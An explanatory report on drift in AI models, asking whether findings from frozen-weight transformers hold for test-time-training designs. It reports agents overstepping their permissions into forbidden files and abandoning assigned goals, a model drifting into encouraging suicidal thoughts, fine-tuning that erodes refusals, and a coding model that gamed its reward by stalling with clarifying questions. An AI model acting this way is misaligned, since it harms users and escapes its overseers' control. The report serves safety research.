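# Do findings about drift in frozen-weight transformers hold for models that update their weights at test time?

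## What is drift, and what does it mean for weights to change while a model runs?

Drift is a change in an AI model's goals, values or safety-relevant behaviour during use, away from what its developers trained it to do or its users told it to do. For example, a coding assistant has drifted if it keeps to its assigned files in the morning but edits forbidden ones by the afternoon. Most of the evidence comes from language models whose weights stay fixed during use. Some newer designs change part of their weights as they process a text, and few studies have measured drift in them directly. Whether findings from fixed-weight models hold for these designs depends on what changes, where it changes and how long the change lasts.

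### Weights, context and attention

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a weight, or parameter, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training does this over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which post-training refines with curated examples and rewards for the outputs that people want. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer.

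At inference, the model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can use at one time. Everything in a session has to fit within that limit: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any files, and the model's earlier replies.

Most current models are transformers, whose central mechanism is attention. For each token, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores both in a cache. To produce the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as nearly lossless recall, but the work per token grows in step with the length of the context.

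A frozen-weight model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so they hold no record of the session. If we write the output as f(c; W), where c is the context and W the weights, only c can vary. Any drift within a session therefore has to come from the text in the context window.

### How training puts values and refusals into the weights

A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Post-training selects one of them, a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant". Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models. They had each model play up to 275 roles and, for each role, averaged its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). These averages varied most along a direction running from roles such as reviewer and consultant to roles such as ghost and bard, and the default Assistant sat close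 to one end. In the one model family where they could check the base model, it already had nearly the same directions. They conclude that post-training steers a model toward a region of the space of roles and only loosely tethers it there.

Refusals look like a similar kind of selection. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, treat alignment training (the part of post-training that teaches safe behaviour) as a routing problem. Pre-training has already given the model representations of harmful content, and alignment training connects them to a refusal instead of a compliant answer. To test this connection, they trained aligned models further on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer (the attack success rate) rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. The internal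 signal for refusal survived in the damaged model, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights.

These were ordinary training runs, done between uses of the model. They provide evidence about how refusals are encoded in the weights, but do not show what happens when a model changes its own weights at inference.

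### Three senses of drift

In research on AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, "drift" mostly means departure from a goal in the prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original instruction-specified goal over time. Their example is a coding agent with permission to modify certain files, which respects the limit at first but gradually expands into forbidden directories. Drift in this sense is measured against an instruction in the context, which may have little to do with the model's values. An agent told to maximise profit that starts buying low-emission stocks has drifted from its prompt, possibly toward a value it learned in training.

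Lu and colleagues study a change in a model's trained character, which they call persona drift. They measure how far the model's activations move away from the default Assistant during a conversation. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. It moved steadily away from the Assistant and ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. Coding questions and other bounded tasks kept models in character. A coding assistant is therefore a poor place to look for persona drift, although it is a good place to look for goal drift.

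Loss of refusals is narrower and easier to measure: researchers count how many requests on a fixed list of harmful ones the model now answers. Persona drift can cause it, but so can a weight change that leaves the model's manner and most of its skills intact. An agent can also stray far from its assigned goal and still refuse every request for malware. A study that measures only one of these three kinds of drift therefore gives little information about the others.

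Auditors of commercial AI services also use "drift" for changes that the provider makes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name. Neither is drift in the sense used here, because using the model did not cause the change, but both can look like it from outside. A customer who finds an assistant behaving differently in June than in January has to rule out that the provider swapped the model before concluding that it drifted with use.

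### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety testing depends on frozen weights, because they keep the model that people use the same as the one evaluators tested. Developers release updates as separate versions, which they can test again.

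Freezing the weights ensures that evaluators test f(c; W) with the same W that the model will use in deployment, but they can only sample the possible contexts c. A session of 100,000 tokens may produce a context unlike any they tested, and goal drift and persona drift in frozen-weight models both arise in such untested contexts. If W also changes during the session, the evaluation covers only the weights the model started with.

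The Oxford essay illustrates the second problem with an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change in response to user feedback. Users push back on its refusals, often for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot becomes a little more compliant each time. After thousands of such exchanges, its refusals no longer match the ones that evaluators recorded. This is a thought experiment, not based on a measured rate of erosion. The essay also states that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". That fairly describes how developers build these models, although Guo and colleagues found that some changes to the weights affect refusals much more than others. They measured how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes in its weights. The strongest direction of change accounted for 49% of the sensitivity captured by the 64 leading directions for refusals, and 27% for science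 questions.

### Where a coding assistant can change

Suppose a software team uses one coding assistant from January to June. On the first day, a developer tells it to edit only the payments directory and to ask before editing anything else. By June, it is editing files all over the codebase without asking. The cause could be in any of four places.

The simplest source of drift is the context. Over a long session, the original instruction stays in the window, but error messages, requests from colleagues and the assistant's own earlier edits accumulate, and each new reply depends on all of them. An edit just outside the payments directory, for example, becomes part of the text that shapes the next edit. This influence disappears when the session closes.

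An external memory file can carry drift from one session to the next. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, each session begins with a fresh context window. It then loads instruction files that developers write and notes that the model writes from their corrections and preferences. According to the documentation, the model treats both as context rather than as enforced configuration. To block an action, a developer has to set up a hook, which is code that runs before the assistant uses a tool. So if the assistant notes that "the team is fine with edits to shared utilities", every later session starts with that line in its context. The weights stay the same throughout, and anyone who finds the line can delete it.

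The assistant might instead have fast weights, which change during inference, alongside slow weights, which are set in training and stay fixed during inference. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes such a model as writing observations into fast weights for later tokens to use, whereas a standard transformer relies only on attention over its cache. In the main design of Tandon and colleagues, attention reaches back about 8,000 tokens in a context of 128,000. To retain earlier information, the model takes a small training step after roughly every 1,000 tokens. These steps, called the inner loop, update only the MLP layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the model's blocks. The outer loop is ordinary training, which here also prepares starting weights that are good to update from. Once the model has generated enough text of its own, it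 takes training steps on that text too, so an out-of-scope edit could change the weights as well as appear in the transcript.

All of that is lost when the next sequence starts again from the original weights, which makes this a reset update. Per-request adaptation is usually a reset update too, because an ordinary model takes a few training steps before it answers one request and the operator then undoes them. A reset update could explain why the assistant strayed on a particular afternoon in March, but it could not explain a habit that lasts until June unless a memory file helped preserve it.

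A habit of that length could come from weight changes that someone keeps. A test-time update is any change to a model's parameters made while the model processes inputs in use. It becomes a carried update if it persists into later sequences, sessions or users. The closest commercial case is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Each released version presumably stays fixed while in use, so Cursor follows the usual order of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, but much faster. This training has already produced unwanted habits. At one point Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying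 questions, because the reward did not penalise code that it never wrote, and the developers had to change the reward. A carried update in the strict sense would skip the release and the tests that come before it.

The team can narrow down the cause by starting a new session with an empty memory file. If the straying stops, the weights that persist between sessions are probably not the cause. This test cannot separate the effect of the context from that of fast weights that reset between sessions, because a new session clears both. To separate them, the team would have to replay the same session with the updates switched off, which in Tandon and colleagues' design would also remove much of the model's memory of the session.

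### What it would mean for a finding to transfer

A drift finding transfers if it also holds in another kind of model. We can judge this more precisely by separating the behaviour researchers measured, the mechanism they proposed and the conditions they worked under, because any of these may carry over to a different architecture when the others don't.

Arike and colleagues studied goal drift in agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. The behaviour they measured was a shortfall in goal-aligned investment. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fitted its goal in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. The proposed mechanism was pattern-matching, in which agents became more prone to continue whatever pattern the preceding text contained as the context grew. The conditions included the four models tested, a goal in the system prompt and messages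 that pushed against that goal. Frozen weights were also a condition, because every model tested had them.

Test conditions affect drift even when the architecture stays the same. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in the same simulation and found almost no drift under the original pressure. But several of those models did drift when they took over from a weaker agent whose transcript already showed drift. Testing only under the original conditions would have suggested that the problem was gone. Findings of little drift therefore need as much care as findings of drift when they are applied to a new design.

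If a model that updates fast weights is given the same task, it can no longer attend to the system prompt once the session runs past the attention window, and information about the goal remains mainly in the updated weights. Pattern-matching over a long transcript might weaken, because the model doesn't keep one verbatim. The drift score could still rise because the information about the goal fades. Both effects are inferences from the architecture. Tandon and colleagues mainly measure prediction loss and speed, which don't show whether a model keeps to a goal.

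The mechanism looks more likely to carry over for refusals. Guo and colleagues traced the damage to MLP layers near the end of the network, and Tandon and colleagues update MLP layers in the last quarter of theirs. But the conditions differ a good deal. Guo and colleagues kept their weight changes, while Tandon and colleagues' updates last for one sequence and start from weights prepared for updating. Each updated block also has a second, fixed MLP to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The overlap in location is a good reason to measure refusals before and after such updates, but it doesn't show whether the updates damage them.

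## How do these architectures update their weights?

Designs that update weights at test time differ in which parameters they change, which loss they reduce and how often they take a step. These choices determine how much of the model an update can change. Some designs add a small memory to each layer and update only that memory. Others train the model's ordinary MLP layers, which also hold knowledge from pre-training.

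### Key-value binding layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced attention's growing cache of keys and values with a small neural network of fixed size. As the model reads, the layer trains this network to predict each token's value from its key, an objective that later papers call key-value binding. For each token, the layer works through four steps:

1. Three matrices of slow weights turn the token's vector into a key k, a value v and a query q.
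2. The small network f, whose fast weights are W, predicts the value from the key. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the real value, ||f(k; W) − v||².
3. The layer computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves W a small step the other way. If η is the step size, the new weights are W − η∇ℓ.
4. The layer passes the query through the updated network, and the result f(q; W) goes on to the rest of the model.

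Sun and colleagues built two versions. In TTT-Linear, f multiplies its input by a single matrix, and in TTT-MLP it is a two-layer network.

Only W changes at inference. The outer loop sets everything else, including the three matrices, the starting weights for each new sequence, and the rule that varies the step size from token to token. In the outer loop, the developers run the inner loop on each training text, measure how well the whole model predicts the next token, and send gradients back through the inner updates. Training therefore determines which kinds of tokens will change the memory strongly at inference. The inner loss contains no term for instructions, values or refusals. A test-time update can affect them only through what the memory returns to later queries.

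### The update in numbers

In the smallest case, the memory is a single number M that multiplies the key. The loss is (Mk − v)² and its gradient with respect to M is 2(Mk − v)k. Suppose M starts at 0, the step size is 0.25, and the text contains a pair with k = 1 and v = 1. The gradient is −2, so M rises to 0.5. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −1 and M rises to 0.75, so each write halves the remaining gap between M and 1.

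Now the same key appears with v = −1. The gradient is 2(0.75 + 1) = 3.5, and M falls by 0.875 to −0.125, so one conflicting pair outweighs two consistent ones. More repetition would hardly have helped. After ten consistent pairs M is 0.999, and a single conflicting pair still takes it just below zero. At this step size the latest pair always counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. A real memory has many weights, and different keys use partly different ones, so it can hold two conflicting values if their keys are distinct enough.

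The outcome also depends on how the layer groups tokens. Updating after every token is slow on modern chips, so Sun and colleagues take tokens in batches of 16 and compute all the gradients in a batch from the weights at its start. If our three pairs fall into one batch, their gradients are −2, −2 and +2, and M ends at 0.5 instead of −0.125. The order of the pairs within the batch no longer matters. Batch size had a large effect on quality. In a model with 125 million parameters, moving from one batch of 2,048 tokens to batches of 16 cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

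### Weights or hidden state?

Sun and colleagues also proved that one version of their layer is identical to linear attention, an older design that drops the softmax step from ordinary attention. In this version, f is a single matrix that starts at zero, the step size is 1/2, and the layer computes every gradient from the starting weights. Each token's gradient is then −2vkᵀ, so each step adds vkᵀ to the matrix. The output for a query q is the sum of vkᵀq over all the tokens so far, which is the formula for linear attention.

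For the simplest of these layers, the difference between a frozen-weight model and a weight-updating one is partly a matter of terminology. Few people would say that a linear-attention model changes its weights while it runs, and Sun and colleagues themselves call W a hidden state and reserve "parameter" for what the outer loop trains.

### Larger chunks and shared memories

Sun and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear performed about as well as Mamba, a recurrent model that compresses text into a fixed-size state. At 8,000 tokens, TTT-Linear did better. Its predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba's levelled off after 16,000.

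Later designs update less often. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) uses window attention to handle nearby tokens so that the memory can update in large chunks. The language models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) use chunks of 4,096 tokens. Their memory provides each token with information only from earlier chunks, and the fast weights reset to their learned initial values between sequences. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a compromise that computes gradients using the weights from the start of the chunk but updates the memory after every token.

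Cai and colleagues also use a different loss, the negative dot product of f(k) and v, which falls as the output extends further in the direction of the value. In the scalar example, this loss makes every pair with v = 1 add the same amount to M, however large M already is. With a step of 0.5, ten repeats would bring M to 5. With a dot-product loss, something else must therefore limit the weights, and Cai and colleagues' language models rescale them in each update.

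Most of these designs give every layer its own memory. Cai and colleagues instead let all layers read and write a shared memory, so a shallow layer can read what a deep layer wrote in the previous chunk. Sharing raised accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval tasks in long texts, by 2.6 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 2.1 points in one with 760 million.

A model can contain such a memory and hardly use it. *Modular TTT* (2026) compared large-chunk models that had window attention over 512 tokens, with the memory switched on and off. With 160 million parameters, the model predicted text better without the memory, and with 930 million the two versions tied. If a model like this showed no extra drift, that would be weak evidence about test-time updates, because the model relied mostly on window attention. Researchers at NVIDIA dispute the usual view that these layers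 memorise key-value pairs.

### Titans: surprise, momentum and decay

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) keeps the squared key-value loss and adds to the update rule. Its neural memory module is a small MLP whose fast weights hold a compressed record of the text so far. The paper calls the gradient "surprise". The gradient is large when the memory predicts a token's value badly. When the memory already predicts the value well, the gradient is small and the memory barely changes. A token that is surprising in this sense might not seem important to a human reader.

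Using surprise alone has a weakness. After a few large steps the gradient can become very small, and the memory then misses whatever follows the striking event. The full rule therefore includes momentum, which carries part of each step forward, and a decay gate, which erases part of the memory:

Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here xₜ is the current token, M is the memory and S is a running total of recent gradients. γ sets how much of that total carries over, η is the step size and α is the share of the memory that the gate erases. The model uses its slow weights to compute γ, η and α from the current token.

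We can repeat the scalar example with α = 0.2 and no momentum. The first pair again takes M to 0.5, because there was nothing to erase. After the second, M is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65, compared with 0.75 before. The conflicting pair then takes it to 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.825 = −0.305. Decay has weakened the older pairs, so the newest one moves M further. Decay also keeps M from rising above about 0.71, however often the first pair repeats. After ten tokens unrelated to this key, only about a tenth of M is left.

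Momentum spreads the effect of one token over the tokens after it. With γ = 0.5 and no decay, the two consistent pairs take M to 0.5 and then to 1.0, and the conflicting pair brings it down to 0.25. On the next token M falls again, to −0.125, even if that token is unrelated to the key.

In a trained model, α depends on the text. An instruction that appears once at the start of a long session could fade in this way, or the gate could stay nearly closed and preserve it. The equations allow both, so only measuring a trained model can show which happens.

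Titans also has persistent tokens, which are learned vectors that the model places in front of every input. They hold knowledge about the task and stay fixed at test time, as do the attention weights and the projections that produce keys, values and queries. Behrouz and colleagues attach the memory to attention in three ways:

- *Memory as context.* The model splits the text into segments. For each segment it queries the memory, puts the result and the persistent tokens in front of the segment, and runs attention over all of it. The attention output then updates the memory.
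- *Memory as gate.* Window attention and the memory process the text side by side, and a gate combines their outputs.
- *Memory as layer.* The text passes through the memory first, and window attention works on what comes out.

With memory as context, the fixed attention weights can limit the influence of what the memory returns, and they also affect what goes into it. With memory as layer, attention has less opportunity to bypass a faulty memory. This is an inference from the architecture, since Behrouz and colleagues tested the three versions only for capability.

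Their largest models had 760 million parameters and trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. The context and gate versions both averaged 52.5% on a set of common-sense tests, against 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. The differences were much larger on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find a detail hidden in a long irrelevant text. On the hardest of these, at 16,000 tokens, the context version scored 95.2%, the memory module without attention scored 80.6%, and the layers of Sun and colleagues scored zero. Removing decay lowered the memory module's accuracy on long contexts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%.

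*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) put the same memory into an agent that has to repeat a series of instructions after a waiting period. The agent learned to use information from up to 20 times further back than its attention window reached. Every episode began from the same learned starting memory, so updates did not carry over between episodes.

### End-to-end test-time training

Tandon and colleagues list Titans and a related design, Nested Learning, as variants of key-value binding. Their own design replaces the separate loss in each layer with the ordinary next-token loss, which compares the model's prediction for each next token in the input text with the actual token. Each update uses the average gradient of this loss over a batch of about 1,000 tokens.

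Standard pre-training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates. In their outer loop, Tandon and colleagues instead run the updates on every training text and measure the loss on each batch using the weights produced by earlier batches. They then adjust the starting weights to reduce that loss, which requires taking gradients of gradients. They tested how much this matters in a toy transformer without attention, which could remember earlier tokens only through its updates. The updates helped only slightly when the starting weights came from standard pre-training, but with starting weights trained in the outer loop, the toy model predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

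The 8,000-token attention window must be at least as long as a batch. Otherwise, tokens would leave the window before the model had used them to update its weights. The embedding, normalisation and attention layers stay fixed at inference because updating them made the outer loop unstable.

Tandon and colleagues chose to update the last quarter of the blocks after trying several amounts in a 24-layer model. When only one or three layers were updated, the model fell behind full attention as the context grew. Updating six layers was enough to keep up, and updating twelve worked about as well. Apparently, a model needs to update a substantial part of its weights to store a long context in them. At 760 million parameters, the final design had 88 million fast weights, about five times as many as a comparable version that updated small MLPs in every layer.

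The choice of loss made a measurable difference. Adding a key-value memory to a window-attention model lowered its test loss from 2.827 to 2.818. In a slightly simplified version, replacing the key-value loss with the next-token loss lowered the test loss from 2.819 to 2.806.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. Their test loss was slightly lower than that of a full-attention transformer, and they kept this advantage as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, got worse relative to full attention. At 128,000 tokens, the model processed its context 2.7 times as fast as full attention, but at 8,000 tokens, where most pre-training takes place, training took 3.4 times as long.

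Part of the advantage in test loss over an ordinary transformer appears within the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the present batch, because later updates will adapt the model to later text. Comparing the model with an ordinary transformer therefore mixes the effect of the updates with that of different starting weights. A drift study would have the same problem, and could avoid it by running one model with its updates on and off.

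Low test loss did not bring good recall of details. On the simplest needle test at 128,000 tokens, full attention found the hidden pass-key 99% of the time, end-to-end training 6% and a key-value memory 1%. These results don't contradict the Titans needle scores, because these models were much larger and were tested on texts eight times as long. But they do show that a model can predict a long text well and still fail to recall a particular line, which may be a user's instruction.

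### Adding updates to existing models

End-to-end training of this kind takes a full pre-training run. Two methods from 2026 start from released language models instead. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates a matrix that those models already have. In a typical MLP layer, two matrices expand the token's vector into a longer list of activations, and a third, the down-projection, maps those activations back to a vector of the original size. Only the down-projection changes at inference, and only in every sixth layer.

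The activations z serve as the key. The target v is a learned mixture of nearby token embeddings, including those of later tokens. After each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the method adds η times the sum of vzᵀ to the down-projection. This is the dot-product update again, so it doesn't correct itself as the weights grow. Feng and colleagues scaled down any single update that exceeded a size limit in their tests on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. They also restore the original weights at the start of each new document.

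Feng and colleagues show in a simplified setting why an update should aim at the next token rather than the current one. When a token from earlier in the text appears again, under their assumptions, an update aimed at the next token raises the score of the token that followed last time and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. An update aimed at the current token does not help. In effect, the weights become better at repeating what came before, so this kind of update might strengthen the pattern-matching that Arike and colleagues proposed as a cause of goal drift. This connection to drift is an inference, because Feng and colleagues measured only capability.

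They began with updates of size zero, so that each model initially behaved exactly as released, and then continued its training. Qwen3-4B was trained on about 35 billion more tokens, and a baseline received the same training without the updates. On RULER, the updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it slightly at 4,000. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens.

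*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* changes the same matrix but uses a different target, the model's own hidden state at the next position in the same layer. It updates in chunks during training and only once per prompt at inference. After reading the prompt, the method uses up to its last 8,192 tokens to find a single change ΔW that brings the layer's outputs closer to their targets:

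minimise ||Y − (W + ΔW)X||² + λ||ΔW||²

The columns of X are the activations and the columns of Y are the targets. The second term penalises large changes, and a cap limits the change to a tenth of the matrix's size. The model keeps the keys and values it computed from the prompt under the old weights, so the new weights affect only the answer. After each answer, the method restores the original matrix.

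This method raised average RULER accuracy by 2.9 to 4.1 points on all four models in the study. On 215 questions about long real documents, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25.6% to 31.2%. The study also tested a simpler update that adds up the correlations between activations and errors without correcting for how often similar activations occur. Common patterns dominated this update, and Llama's RULER average fell from 55.8% to 12.6%. A badly scaled update can therefore severely damage a model within a single prompt, even when it changes only one matrix in each of six layers out of 32.

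In the same study, all four models did worse with In-Place Test-Time Training than as released. Most of the loss came from the extra training the study gave each model, which was at most 2 billion tokens. On the three larger models, this training lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points even without test-time updates, and adding In-Place updates changed the lowered scores by less than 2 points in either direction. Feng and colleagues reported gains from In-Place Test-Time Training, but they measured them against a baseline that had received the same extra training as their models.

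Both studies used base models, as did Tandon and colleagues. Base models have had no post-training, so the experiments could not show whether test-time updates erode an assistant's character or refusals.

### Per-request adaptation

The remaining approach needs no special architecture, only a small training set that the operator assembles for each request. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines test-time training as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance, which includes this approach. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates methods that prepare a suitable objective during the original training from those that adapt an off-the-shelf model. Tent, for example, adapts an off-the-shelf model by making it more confident in its own predictions. This requires no correct answers, but it can reinforce a confident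 mistake.

Tandon and colleagues describe systems that train at test time on examples that resemble the test input, drawn from the original training data, or on altered copies of the examples in a puzzle. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, generates easier versions of the problem and trains on them with reinforcement learning. The training objective might therefore be next-token prediction, a reward or something else, and the operator can update any part of the network.

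One method for long prompts, query-side TTT, takes 32 small gradient steps on 128-token passages from the prompt before the model answers. It adapts the query side of attention and reuses the cached keys and values. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* included it as a baseline. The method raised average RULER accuracy by less than a point on three models and lowered it by 4.7 points on Mistral-7B.

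Per-request adaptation trains an ordinary model that no outer loop has prepared for these steps. Tandon and colleagues' toy model gained very little under the same condition. Per-request adaptation is also the closest of these approaches to the fine-tuning runs in which Guo and colleagues damaged refusals, because both apply ordinary training to an ordinary model. But those runs kept their weight changes, unlike per-request adaptation, and 32 steps on part of the attention mechanism may be a much smaller intervention. Per-request adaptation is the easiest of these designs to test for drift, since an operator can apply it to a chat model that already refuses harmful requests.

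The table compares the designs as their developers tested them, with query-side TTT as the example of per-request adaptation.

| Design | What changes at inference | Inner-loop loss | How often | What stays fixed | When the change ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value binding layers (TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP) | A small network in each memory layer | Squared error between predicted and real value | Every 16 tokens; every 4,096 in one large-chunk design | Projections, step-size rule, rest of the model | End of the sequence |
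| Titans | The neural memory module | The same, with momentum and decay in the update | Each token, with the computation grouped in chunks | Attention, projections, gate rules, persistent tokens | End of the episode in Decision Titan |
| End-to-end test-time training | MLP layers in the last quarter of blocks | Next-token prediction | About every 1,000 tokens | Attention, embeddings, normalisation, a second MLP in each updated block | End of the sequence |
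| In-Place Test-Time Training | The MLP down-projection in every sixth layer | Dot product with a mixture of nearby and upcoming tokens | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens | All other weights | End of the document |
| Test-time training with next-token prediction | The MLP down-projection in six or seven layers | Squared error against the next position's hidden state, with a penalty on large changes | Once per prompt | All other weights, and the prompt's cached keys and values | After the answer |
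| Per-request adaptation (query-side TTT) | The query side of attention | A self-supervised loss on passages from the prompt | 32 steps before the answer | Cached keys and values | Usually after the answer |

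## What have drift studies of frozen-weight models found, and what do they assume?

Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms for drift in frozen-weight models. A model may imitate patterns in its context, attend less to early instructions as the context grows, favor its trained values over its instructions, or misapply stored memories about a user. These mechanisms depend on different parts of the architecture, so test-time updates could strengthen one and weaken another.

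### Imitating the transcript

In the stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues built, the agent's goal is either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. For 30 simulated quarters, it receives emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, final drift scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only one, and that it should completely ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

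Even with the stronger prompt, agents drifted again when they had to maximise profit temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were worse at selling the high-emission stocks they already held than at choosing new stocks.

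A long temporary phase moves the original instruction further back and fills the context with examples of profit-seeking. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues first replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply in almost every case, which suggests that distance alone was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, and it tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most in the original test.

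They call this second result only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings can't trade, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal. The experiment shows that models imitate their own earlier replies, but not that they pick up a goal this way.

Swapping transcripts between models gives more direct evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks when it continued its own transcripts, but sometimes did when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Menon and colleagues extended this test to newer models by letting GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps under pressure and then handing the simulation to another model for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned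 to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a 32-step temporary phase.

Some of this inherited drift may not be imitation. In the harder version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks that GPT-4o mini had left them. The score counts current holdings, so a model that takes over a bad portfolio starts with a high score and has to act to lower it. Unclear instructions also contributed. With a system prompt that explicitly included existing holdings in the budget, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently instead of struggling with it, although most other models changed little.

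A further experiment avoids the problem of another agent's mistakes by using each model's own actions. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, as instructed, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. For some models, then, a record of their own correct behaviour can outweigh a new instruction at the start of the context.

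One rival explanation is that these models give too little priority to the system prompt in general. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. They found that priority for the system prompt explains little of the difference between models. Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the system prompt but was among the models most prone to inherited drift, while the Gemini models usually obeyed the user but switched goals reliably in the previous experiment. Drift also depended on the setting. When the agents sorted a queue of emergency-room patients instead of trading stocks, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from an agent under pressure.

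Imitation can also help a model keep following its instructions. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, found that models followed early instructions as well or better in longer tasks than in shorter ones. The paper suggests that the models copied earlier replies in the context that had obeyed the instructions. If so, a long transcript is risky mainly when it already contains the wrong behaviour.

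### Fading attention to early instructions

An older explanation for drift is that models attend less to an instruction as more text follows it. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model, talked to itself. They attributed the drift to declining attention to the system prompt.

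At each step, an attention mechanism divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens it can attend to. If it divided the weight evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others would receive a share of P/(P + t). A 500-token prompt would get half the weight after 500 more tokens, and 0.5% after 99,500. Trained models do not divide the weight evenly, so this is only a baseline.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal state. Xiang gave small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in internal state had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the length of the shared text. Beyond the first layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At α = 0.6, a text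 ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the difference. Changing one word of the prompt and replacing the whole prompt produced initial differences of different sizes, but these shrank at similar rates.

Xiang also provides some causal evidence. Raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel the dilution stopped the decline in models at an early stage of training. A mild boost made models follow instructions better, though they also began to echo those instructions. But in conversations of several turns, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text. Extra attention to an instruction therefore helps, but this experiment doesn't show that fading attention caused the models to stray.

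Xiang's main measurement also leaves out the effect of the model's own replies, which matters in a real session. A model normally writes part of the later text, and its replies carry the prompt's influence forward. An agent that obeyed an instruction for 50 turns has 50 examples of obedience in its context, even if it hardly attends to the instruction any more. Fading attention and imitation may therefore interact. As the instruction's influence weakens, the recent transcript has more influence, whether it shows obedience or drift.

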